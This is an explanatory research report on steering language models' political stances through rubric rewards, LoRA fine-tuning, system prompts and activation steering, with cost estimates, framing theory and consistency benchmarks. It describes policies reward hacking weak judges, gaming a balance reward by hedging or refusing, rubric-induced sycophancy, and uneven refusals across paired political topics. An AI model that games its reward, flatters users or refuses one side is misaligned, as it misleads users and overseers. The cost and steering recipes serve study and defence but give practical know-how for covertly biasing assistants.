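Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the results of training depend on the judge. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. Under the weak judge, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.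 Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb.

The weaker and stronger judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, credited answers with claims they never made, or gave credit for being on the right topic. The last mistake could affect a political criterion. A judge checking for an argument in favour of rent control might reward any answer that dwells on tenants' hardship, and training would then make the assistant write more about hardship without making it argue more for rent control.

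A strong judge solved only part of the problem. Judges that had the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges asked for an overall opinion without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A single criterion usually leaves more unspecified than a rubric, so a policy trained on a single criterion may lose quality in ways the score doesn't measure.

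Using a single criterion also rules out the defence in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which omits some criteria at random during training so that the policy cannot settle into satisfying one fixed list. The nearest equivalent is to rotate the criterion's wording, as Kundu and colleagues did with their nine versions of the broad principle. A developer can still monitor for hacking by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers and tracking the gap between its scores and those used in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to find out when a policy begins to exploit them.

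According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a policy rewarded only for balance learns to hack the reward by hedging, refusing or listing both sides without answering, so that project also scores helpfulness.

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to politics. Gaebler and colleagues tried to prevent this by making a fifth of their training examples ordinary instructions and answers. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable. On an instruction-following test, the tuned versions of Gemma mostly scored higher than the original model, while those of Qwen and GPT-OSS mostly scored lower than their originals. Each test had only 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise. Gaebler and colleagues used the imitation method, and they say that stronger optimisation, in which the policy writes its own answers, might have worse side effects.

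### What a run costs

Changing all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by leaving each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, $B$ and $A$ have 131,072 entries between them, or 0.8% as many.

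According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little information a score carries, perhaps one bit per answer, which even the smallest LoRA can store. The company did not test political criteria, but Gaebler and colleagues shifted their models' politics with a rank-16 LoRA applied only to the attention matrices, a placement that did worse than others in the company's tests. However, *Structure Over Scale* found that raising the rank past a threshold in GRPO could make a model fail beyond recovery.

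The cost depends mostly on how many answers must be written, judged and trained on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes GRPO runs of 1,000 steps with 128 answers per step, eight to a question, so each run needs 128,000 answers and as many judge calls. A rubric multiplies the judging because each answer is graded on every criterion. Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of their criteria and needed about 2.35 million grades for Gemma alone, whereas one criterion would have taken roughly 26,000.

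Thinking Machines also sells LoRA training by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. For Qwen3-8B, the company's *Models & Pricing* lists $0.195 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written and $0.44 per million trained on. The training price was due to rise from $0.40 to $0.44 on 17 July 2026 (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*).

The estimate below applies these prices to a run of 128,000 answers. It assumes 100-token questions, 400-token answers and 600-token judge prompts. Qwen3-8B is the judge in both columns. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a far larger open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

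| Step | Tokens | Policy: Qwen3-8B | Policy: Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reads the questions | 12.8 million | $2.50 | $76.80 |
| Policy writes the answers | 51.2 million | $30.72 | $1,280.00 |
| Judge reads question, answer and criterion | 76.8 million | $14.98 | $14.98 |
| Training on questions and answers | 64 million | $28.16 | $2,048.00 |
| Total | | about $76 | about $3,420 |

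The judge's one-word verdicts add less than ten cents to the cost. A person judging one answer a minute would need more than 2,100 hours to do the work the judge does for $15. At the $35 an hour that xAI paid its lowest-paid tutors, that would cost about $75,000.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used roughly 500 prompts for each of its two objectives. A smaller run with 500 prompts, eight answers per prompt and four passes would generate 16,000 answers and cost just under $10. Imitation would cost about $4 under the same assumptions, which covers nine answers to each of 1,000 questions, then two training passes over the winning answers and 250 general examples.

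These figures leave out staff time, testing and failed attempts, which could easily cost more than the successful run. Huynh, writing for a company that also sells computing, estimates that for small models Thinking Machines charges two to four times the price of the raw computing. Time isn't much of an obstacle either, since the 4-billion-parameter run by Xie and colleagues took less than nine hours.

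A larger policy makes writing answers and training on them more expensive, but it doesn't change the number of prompts, the number of judge calls or the price of a given judge. The relevant size is the number of parameters a model uses per token, which can be far below its total. GPT-OSS-20B has 21 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion per token, and it costs less to train than Qwen3-8B. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion per token. It also reasons in writing before every answer, so training it would cost more than the table shows. Even so, a few thousand dollars is within reach of a small organisation or a determined individual.

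### Prompts and activation steering

A system prompt needs no training. A 200-token instruction to Qwen3-8B would cost about $39 per million conversations at the same prices, so saving money is rarely a reason to train the model instead.

How reliably a prompt moves a stance is less certain. In January 2026, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* reported on nine models and 24 issues. In 118 of the 216 cases, none of the alternative prompts changed the model's stance. The researchers tried four methods: putting an argument for the other side before the question, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the wording, and asking in a local language. The opposing argument changed 45 stances, more than any other method. GPT-5, for example, first called the Arab Spring mainly a movement for democracy, then reversed itself after a brief counter-argument. The figure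 of 118 is an upper limit, since more methods could only have lowered it. The local-language tests also covered only 18 of the issues and lacked results for two of the models.

All of these were prompts a user might type, rather than system prompts ordering the model to take a side, which would probably work more often. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used system prompts alone to produce the left-leaning and right-leaning examples its judge needed. The results from user prompts are more informative about defence, because they suggest that users often cannot change a model's stance by rephrasing the question.

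An operator can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They fed it 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and used probes to find the attention heads, small components within each layer, whose activations best separated the two groups. For each of the best 256 heads, a quarter of the total, they took the average activation for each group and computed the direction from one average to the other:

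$$v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert}$$

While the model wrote its answers, the program added a multiple of $v$ to each head's output. This shifted the model's answers to the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, whichever way the researchers chose. Directions computed from English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

The side effects varied widely by language. At one setting, the average number of unusable answers in Turkish rose from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, while in English it never exceeded 1.4. The researchers tested steering on only one model, and forced choices on a questionnaire are weak evidence of how well a steered model would write a paragraph on housing.

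System prompts and steering both depend on whoever runs the model. The system prompt must accompany every conversation, and steering requires software that alters the activations every time the model answers. Training removes this dependence, which is especially clear in the imitation experiment. Gaebler and colleagues needed explicit instructions to get one-sided answers into their pools, but they deleted those instructions before training and left only the question and the chosen answer. The tuned models still showed the political shift when tested on new questions without any instruction.

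## How far one criterion moves a model's stance

Changing what a reward favours can shift a mid-sized open model's political answers across about the same range that existing assistants cover. The evidence comes mainly from Gaebler and colleagues, who moved three models towards liberal or conservative answers with 1,000 political training examples per run. However, their reward was a rubric, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains an assistant on a one-sentence political criterion and measures how far its stances move. Any estimate of a single criterion's effect therefore depends on how closely the rubric experiment resembles that case.

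### Turning a political weight up and down

The three models were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The rubric came from the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude, which describes how the assistant should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 broke it down into the 329 criteria, which cover matters such as overstated certainty and overly harsh feedback. Many of these never come up in a given kind of conversation, so the experiments used only the 89 that either drew answers different enough to be informative or were ones the researchers wanted to adjust.

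Two of the 89 criteria score how fully an answer develops the liberal and the conservative argument. An earlier draft had a single criterion for political balance, which could not distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

To set the starting weights, each model read the whole constitution and picked the best answer from a pool, then the best of those left, until it had ranked them all. The researchers fitted the weights that best predicted these rankings. The weighted sum is the baseline reward $r_0$, a rough numerical version of the constitution as that model interprets it. They then changed only the two political weights, by equal and opposite amounts:

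$$r'(x,y)=r_0(x,y)+\frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma_{\text{pol}}\,\bigl(g_{\text{right}}(x,y)-g_{\text{left}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{left}}$ are the scores for conservative and liberal argument, and $\sigma_{\text{pol}}$ is the standard deviation of the baseline reward across the political training answers. Positive values of $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ favour conservative argument and negative values favour liberal argument. The researchers tried −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3.

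Suppose a balanced answer about rent control scores 1.5 standard deviations higher on the baseline reward than a one-sided answer, and the one-sided answer scores two levels higher for conservative argument than for liberal argument. With the dial at 1, the one-sided answer gains one standard deviation and still loses. With the dial at 3, it gains three and wins. Each direction also had an "infinite" setting, in which the answer with the largest gap between the two argument scores in that direction won, and the rest of the reward only broke ties.

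A language model wrote 2,000 questions about American politics, such as "What do you think about stricter gun control?", with roughly equal numbers in left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording. The questions covered 25 families of issues. Eighteen families, including immigration, taxation, policing and housing, provided 1,000 questions for training, 200 for fitting the reward and 200 for testing. Another 200 test questions came from the seven families that the researchers kept out of training: abortion, climate and energy, free speech and media, gender and sexuality, guns, race, and religion in public life.

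Each setting of the criterion gave the model a different set of winning answers to imitate. The training file had 2,500 examples: 1,000 political questions, 1,000 potentially harmful requests and 500 general instructions. Training made two passes through the file in batches of 16, which is only about 310 weight updates.

### The size of the shift

Each tuned model then wrote one new answer to every test question. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the answers without the questions and judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like them more. It scored each answer from −3 (strong liberal lean) to +3 (strong conservative lean), giving zero to answers that favoured neither side or that it could not interpret.

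All three models gave more conservative answers as the dial went up, on both the trained and the held-out issues. To show how large the change was, Gaebler and colleagues put the same questions to existing open and closed models. The tuned models spanned a comparable range, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range. Changing the dial setting on one of these models can therefore make about as much political difference as switching from the most liberal assistant in the comparison to the most conservative.

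That range may be narrower than it sounds. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played scenarios, from −100 (most conservative ideals) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. If the comparison models were similarly bunched, a tuned model could be more conservative than all of them without being very conservative by the standards of American voters.

The distance between two settings is also more reliable than a model's exact place on the scale. If GPT-5.6 Luna has a lean of its own, it may misplace the zero point, but much of that error would cancel out in a comparison between two tuned models. An average near zero is ambiguous because it could come from 200 even-handed answers or from 100 strongly liberal and 100 strongly conservative ones.

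A model trained only on one-sided answers about subjects like taxes and immigration also changed its answers about abortion and guns, which were held out of training and are among the most divisive issues in American politics. A company that checked only the issues in the training file would miss this. But the held-out questions differed from the training questions only in topic. Both sets were short English questions about the United States that asked the model directly for its view.

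### What else changed

Changing the political setting had little effect on harmfulness. A judge scored how far the models' answers to requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, enabled harm, and the scores stayed fairly stable across political settings. This is probably partly because the training file always included 1,000 harmful requests, and in the infinite settings the political scores played no part in choosing the answers to them. Training on political questions alone would leave out these requests, and its effect on refusals is unknown.

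The weight on helpfulness also had some effect on political stance. When the researchers raised it, some models became more liberal, particularly Gemma at the strongly conservative settings.

Scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (instruction-following) did not vary much with the political setting, so Qwen's and GPT-OSS's lower IFEval scores look like an effect of fine-tuning in general. However, a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed, because a score of 75% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

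### From two weights to one sentence

The finite settings are weak evidence about the effect of a single criterion. Even at 3, the other 87 items still count, so an answer must also do reasonably well on qualities such as accuracy and clarity to win. These settings show the effect of altering a small part of a large rubric, which is a realistic way to change a model but differs from using one criterion alone.

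The infinite settings rank answers by political argument first, which makes them the closest published case to a reward with one political criterion. Once the reward selects the most one-sided answer in every pool, a heavier weight cannot change the selection. A one-sentence criterion applied to the same pools could not select more one-sided answers either, at least as the two scores measure them.

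A single criterion might do worse than the rubric. The rubric subtracts one side's score from the other's, so an answer that makes both cases well gains nothing. A criterion that asked only for one side's argument would give that answer full marks. The criterion could also ask for the contrast, but then the judge would have to apply both parts, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept answers that meet only half of a two-part requirement.

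The task was easier than it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning because the candidate answers were written under instructions meant to put one-sided answers in every pool. A policy that writes its own answers during training might list both sides nearly every time, leaving the judge little to choose between. GRPO's rescaling could still amplify small differences, so it is unclear whether the policy would move more or less than in the imitation experiment.

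Gaebler and colleagues trained each setting once, so they did not directly measure how much the result would vary between runs. A fluke is unlikely, though, because the change went in the same direction in three model families. A second version of the reward, which stopped the fitted weights from rewarding undesirable behaviour, gave similar results. The researchers have released all 445 sets of LoRA matrices, along with the prompts, answers and grades, so others can check the measurements.

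Political scores have also worked as a reward for reducing slant in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, which used a similar judge. The combined evidence makes it likely that one well-understood political criterion can noticeably shift a mid-sized model, but it doesn't establish that a single sentence would match the full range of the rubric experiment.

### An earlier demonstration

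Moving a small model's politics was already cheap in 2024. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) worked with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two open models that are now old. It took posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning sections of Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, scored each post from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the intended ideology. A language model was thus already following a written instruction to judge what counted as a good political example, although it graded training text and not the answers of the model being trained.

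The larger model then wrote a question for each post and one answer from each political side. This produced 2,800 pairs for the right-leaning version and 2,300 for the left-leaning one. LoRA training with DPO on these pairs ran on a single GPU.

Agiza and colleagues tracked the models during training with the Political Compass questionnaire and a few open prompts. The prompts asked directly about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right). Both measures moved in the intended direction. The evaluation included no held-out topics or general tests of ability.

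The quality of the training text visibly affected the answers. Models trained directly on social media posts answered in the same style, such as "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." One model with left-leaning training described itself as a libertarian and ended its answer with a sentence fragment. Training on the synthetic pairs led to longer and more coherent answers. Unlike this experiment, Gaebler and colleagues' experiment two years later used a reward that someone could adjust in either direction, kept some topics out of training, and checked for side effects.

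### Why training on one topic reaches others

Spread to held-out topics also occurred outside the rubric experiment. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One version learned right-leaning answers, another left-leaning and a third balanced. The training answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. A judge then placed the models' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

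The table gives the average shift on subjects outside the training data. Positive numbers are leftward and negative numbers rightward.

| Training data | Model | Left-leaning version | Right-leaning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 academic answers on economics | GPT-4.1 | +0.168 | −0.186 |
| 62 practical answers on business and finance | GPT-4.1 | +0.131 | −0.135 |
| 200 academic answers on economics | Gemma 3 12B | +0.09 | −0.04 |

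A change of about 0.17 on a scale of 1 is substantial for 200 examples, and scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original. Gemma moved much less, especially to the right. But Gaebler and colleagues moved the same base model across the whole range of existing assistants, so the amount and variety of political training data probably matter a good deal.

The model with balanced economics answers also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so part of the rightward shift may be unrelated to one-sidedness. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, the partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The large shifts therefore depend partly on measuring open-ended answers.

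Some answers became extreme. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model argued that a meaningful redistribution of power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. One right-leaning version attributed most of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white people to genes. Extremity also rose in the direction opposite to the training. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, the right-leaning model's score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, not far below the left-leaning model's 0.37. Fine-tuning may have made the models less restrained in general, as well as giving them a political lean.

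Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt instead of training on them. On economics, this produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects it produced much less, and very little with the right-leaning examples. The prompt seems to have taught the model how to answer a type of question, while training changed it more broadly.

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers and then answers everything as that person. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* proposes a more mechanical explanation for small Llama and Qwen models, that some "political neurons" affect answers across topics. Simple word association may also play a part. When asked about physical directions, the right-leaning GPT-4.1 chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard"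 more often than the original, and the left-leaning version chose them less often.

The direction of the spread isn't always predictable. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both versions answered political questions very differently from the original model, but their answers usually shifted in similar ways, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. The direction is probably easier to predict when the training text contains political argument, as it did in the rubric experiment.

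### Why so little training may be enough

The most likely reason is that the models could already write one-sided political answers. In the rubric experiment, they did so on request before any fine-tuning. Training only had to change which kind of answer they gave by default, a far smaller task than teaching them the arguments.

Tam looked for a partisan direction inside Llama 3.1 8B in a study comparing its base and chat versions. A probe fitted to the chat model's hidden states, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, found a direction that separates the two parties. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe ranks them correctly about 93% of the time. On the 84 sentence openings, scores along this direction ran from −0.01 to 0.39 for the chat model and from −0.5 to 1.25 for the base model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores cannot be read directly as partisan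 leanings, because the direction came from the chat model.

A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, broke the hidden states down into thousands of narrower features. Five of these had recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or progressive advocacy. These five activated on some of the 84 openings in the base model but on none in the chat model.

The next experiment tested whether two of the five features affect what the models write. Adding the anti-Biden feature to the base model's hidden states made it call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the chat model still described them neutrally after the same change. In earlier work, however, steering the chat model along the whole partisan direction, rather than a single feature, did produce partisan text and even reversed its stance, though sometimes towards the wrong party.

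If other models work the same way, stance tuning would only need to change their tendency to answer neutrally. Llama 3.1's post-training used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet compared a model's internals before and after stance tuning to see whether the partisan direction drives its answers again. For now, the models' ability to argue either side on request is stronger evidence for this account.

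### Criteria that never mention the stance

A criterion on a seemingly harmless subject can still shift what a model agrees with. Researchers at Meta tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study of sycophancy, assistants' tendency to agree with users when they shouldn't.

The researchers started from a catalogue of 3,602 values and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, among them supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, and a second rubric that rewarded the opposite. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each rubric separately, for 40 runs in all. They then tested each trained model on 3,328 messages in which a user makes a claim, and counted how often it failed to challenge claims it should have challenged.

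After 1,000 steps, models trained to favour a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, and models trained on the opposite in 36.9%. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The rate for a model trained with a neutral judge was 37.9%, so emphasising a value raised it by only about 2 points. The average gap was still growing when training stopped, after measuring 0.3 points at step 10, 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500.

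The pressure to agree with users was visible in the rubrics but not in the names of the values. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A language model introduced this pressure when it spelled out what the value meant. With only a one-sentence criterion, the judge does that interpretation internally, so nobody can read it.

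If an assistant became more agreeable, the shift would be hard to detect by measuring its lean. For example, if one user insists that rent control ruins cities and another insists that it saves them, the assistant would tell both users they are right, and its average position would not change.

With 20 values picked at random, the gap went in both directions, so the result doesn't mean that every pleasant-sounding value makes a model sycophantic. The rubric study, by contrast, used reinforcement learning on answers the policy wrote itself and found modest effects, but its rubrics weren't designed to change a stance and its model was much smaller. It therefore can't show how far a criterion aimed directly at a political position would move a model's stance under the same kind of training.

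### Larger models, later training and long conversations

The largest model in these fine-tuning experiments is probably GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025 and is well behind today's leading systems. It learned from fixed answers rather than a reward. *Thomson* (2026) shows that developers use written standards for contested issues at a larger scale. Its developers worked with experts to collect such issues for more than 100 countries, generated policies for handling each, and penalised the model for refusing to engage where users might have a legitimate need. They aimed to make the model follow a constitution, so the work doesn't measure how far a frontier model would move towards one side.

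Current assistants also tend to reason in writing before they answer. In the rubric experiment, the researchers switched this off for Qwen and made GPT-OSS start with its final answer. Graham and colleagues likewise tested only models that do not reason first. Reasoning first might lead a tuned model back to a balanced answer, or it might help the model build a better case for the implanted stance.

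None of these studies trained a tuned model further on other material to see whether the stance lasted. That matters especially for open-weight models, which businesses often fine-tune again for their own products. Graham and colleagues tested a related case by mixing the economics examples with an equal number of general ones during training. The left-leaning version kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning version kept a significant shift in only two of ten subject areas. General data added afterwards could have a stronger or weaker effect than data mixed in from the start.

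The training method may also affect how well a shift in stance holds up. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that speaks for political parties. According to its developers, supervised fine-tuning alone didn't remove the model's tendency to stay neutral, and adversarial prompts brought it back, so they added DPO to make neutral answers less likely. Gaebler and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and tested their models with plain questions, so a determined user might have been able to undo some of the shift.

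Their tests also covered only one reply. *PoliticsBench* followed its eight models through four stages of role-play, and none moved by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale. But these models had whatever lean their developers had left in them, and a recently implanted stance may be less stable.

Users also bring their own views into a conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that placing a paragraph describing the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, more than twice the average gap between the Meta rubrics. The increase fell to 2.4 points when a long run of science, mathematics and coding questions separated the description from the user's message. An implanted stance is in the weights and doesn't fade this way, but the user's opinions keep accumulating in the text the model reads. Nobody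 has measured which has more influence after fifty messages.

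## How a stance appears as framing in ordinary answers

Most of the tests described so far used direct questions about a model's views. Users more often ask for other things, such as a summary of a news story, an explanation of a policy or a draft of a letter. A viewpoint can still reach them through what the answer includes, what comes first and which words it uses. Communication researchers call this framing, and they studied it in newspapers and speeches long before chatbots existed.

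### What framing is

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, for instance by placing them early or repeating them. What a writer leaves out matters as much as what they include. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though many texts do only some of this. American news during the cold war, for example, tended to treat a foreign civil war as the problem, blame communist rebels, condemn their "atheistic aggression" and recommend US support for the other side.

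The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how much wording alone can change people's choices. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. As Entman recounts, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the researchers described the same programmes by deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, which was now presented as 400 people dying.

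Political frames usually stress different relevant considerations, so they are rarely equivalent in this strict sense. In one survey Entman cites, most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued in 2007 that a frame can affect an opinion only if the reader already understands the consideration it raises and has it in mind. Readers who think carefully also judge whether that consideration is a good reason. In their experiments, a frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, but competition didn't eliminate framing effects. A user who asks one assistant and reads nothing else on the subject may never see an opposing frame.

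Agenda setting affects which issues people think about, while framing affects which aspects of an issue stand out. An assistant would be setting the agenda if it brought up rent control whenever someone asked about moving to New York. An argument, unlike a frame, gives reasons for a conclusion, so readers can see the conclusion and dispute it. These boundaries are blurred in practice. AURA Lab, a university research group, notes that scholars disagree about where framing ends and agenda setting begins, and that some use "framing" so broadly that it explains little.

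### One request, two answers

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of the debate over rent control. The assistant might write either of these:

- "Rent control protects sitting tenants, who can stay in homes they would otherwise lose. Most economists claim that it may leave newcomers with fewer homes, because landlords take flats off the market."
- "Rent control leaves newcomers with fewer homes, because it drives flats off the market, as most economists point out. It may help sitting tenants, who can stay in homes they would otherwise lose."

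| | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Opens with the tenants who gain | Opens with the newcomers who lose |
| Wording | The policy "protects"; economists "claim" | The policy "drives flats off"; economists "point out" |
| Caveats | "May" goes with the harm | "May" goes with the benefit |
| Blame | Landlords remove the flats | The policy removes the flats |

Neither answer recommends anything, and both mention the same gains, losses and expert opinion. Most of the differences are easy to defend individually. An answer has to put one point first, and it is true both that landlords decide to withdraw a flat and that the policy gives them a reason to. The slant comes from every choice favouring the same side.

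Both answers would also pass a simple check for balance, since each includes the other side's main point. Entman thinks journalists often mistake this for balance. They follow the rules of objective reporting and scatter a few opposing facts through a story, but one interpretation still dominates. For Entman, balance means making two interpretations equally easy for an inattentive reader to notice.

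### Summaries, explanations and drafts

A summary leaves out most of the story, so some selection is unavoidable. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured framing in news summaries by 27 models. Language models did most of the labelling, with 320 expert labels as a check. The models' summaries often had higher rates of framing than human-written ones, including in stories about science and public health. The study measured whether a summary was framed, not whom the framing favoured.

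*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 articles, drawn evenly from left, centre and right, under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. The summaries tended to drift towards the centre, so a user who wants to know what a partisan article argues gets a milder version of it. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models relay the positions of political parties, counts softening a party's rhetoric as a fault, along with praising the party, criticising it or adding loaded language.

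Slant is harder to assess in drafts because the user often asks for one side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini gave more polarised answers to requests for writing help than to other requests, and attributes this mostly to the model following instructions. Someone who asks for a letter opposing rent control should get one. To find a slant, a tester has to check whether someone who asks for a letter supporting rent control gets an equally good one.

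### Comparing matched topics

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a May 2026 study by Phan, Kim and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, builds a test on this comparison. The researchers paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, labour unions with the Chamber of Commerce, and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They made the same request of every model about both topics in a pair, such as to argue that each is good or to give evidence that each is wrong. Using five request templates and four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) for each topic pair produces 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

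In one example, GPT-5.5 received the same request twice, once to criticise Islam and once to criticise Christianity. For Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered to criticise particular doctrines or movements. For Christianity, it gave a long list of harms, from abuse cover-ups to colonialism, and blamed the religion and its institutions. A user who saw only one of the answers would have little reason to suspect a double standard.

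A judge looks for such differences with the help of a taxonomy of 38 techniques in seven categories.

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Citing only the studies that support one side |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying an inconvenient point in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | One side "notes", the other "alleges" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | "Mistakes were made", with no mention of who made them |
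| Sourcing and authority | 5 | "The respected analyst" against "the partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Meeting a criticism by pointing to the critic's own side |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding stronger evidence from one side |

The first metric, Sentiment Consistency, measures whether rhetoric and framing are alike across a pair of answers. The judge reads both together and marks the difference as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge reads each answer alone and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues average each set of ratings and report the average as a percentage, where higher is better.

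The helpfulness metric's name is a little misleading, because the metric averages helpfulness across the two sides and doesn't compare them. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as a model that half-helped both. Sentiment Consistency should show the difference.

A model can do well on either metric alone without being fair. One that hedges, moralises and lists both sides whatever the request is consistent in its framing but doesn't help the user. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, scored 48.6% on Sentiment Consistency, better than any of the newer commercial models in the table below, but only 24.4% on Helpfulness Consistency. A model that fully adopts whatever view the prompt invites has the opposite profile. Phan and colleagues expect it to fail on Sentiment Consistency because each answer manipulates the reader in its own direction. That doesn't quite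 follow, because the metric compares two answers, and a model that exaggerated equally for both sides would look consistent unless the judge penalised the exaggeration itself.

These were the results for models current in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Several of their makers have since released successors.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
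| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

No commercial model reached 50% for framing. The percentages measure how unevenly a model treated the paired topics, not which side it favoured. Two Grok models differ by 22 points, so a maker's reputation is a poor guide to a particular version. Scores also depend heavily on how the request is phrased. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% when asked to argue a position and 18% when asked to "tell me" how good or bad something was.

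When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt with the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

### Training towards the midpoint

The training method, Political Consistency Training, targets both metrics at once. Phan and colleagues took Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model keep the roughly 500 topics with a clear left–right divide. From these they made 500 requests to say how good or bad something is, to reward helpfulness, and 500 of the form "Tell me about [topic]", to reward balanced framing. They then trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and LoRA, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

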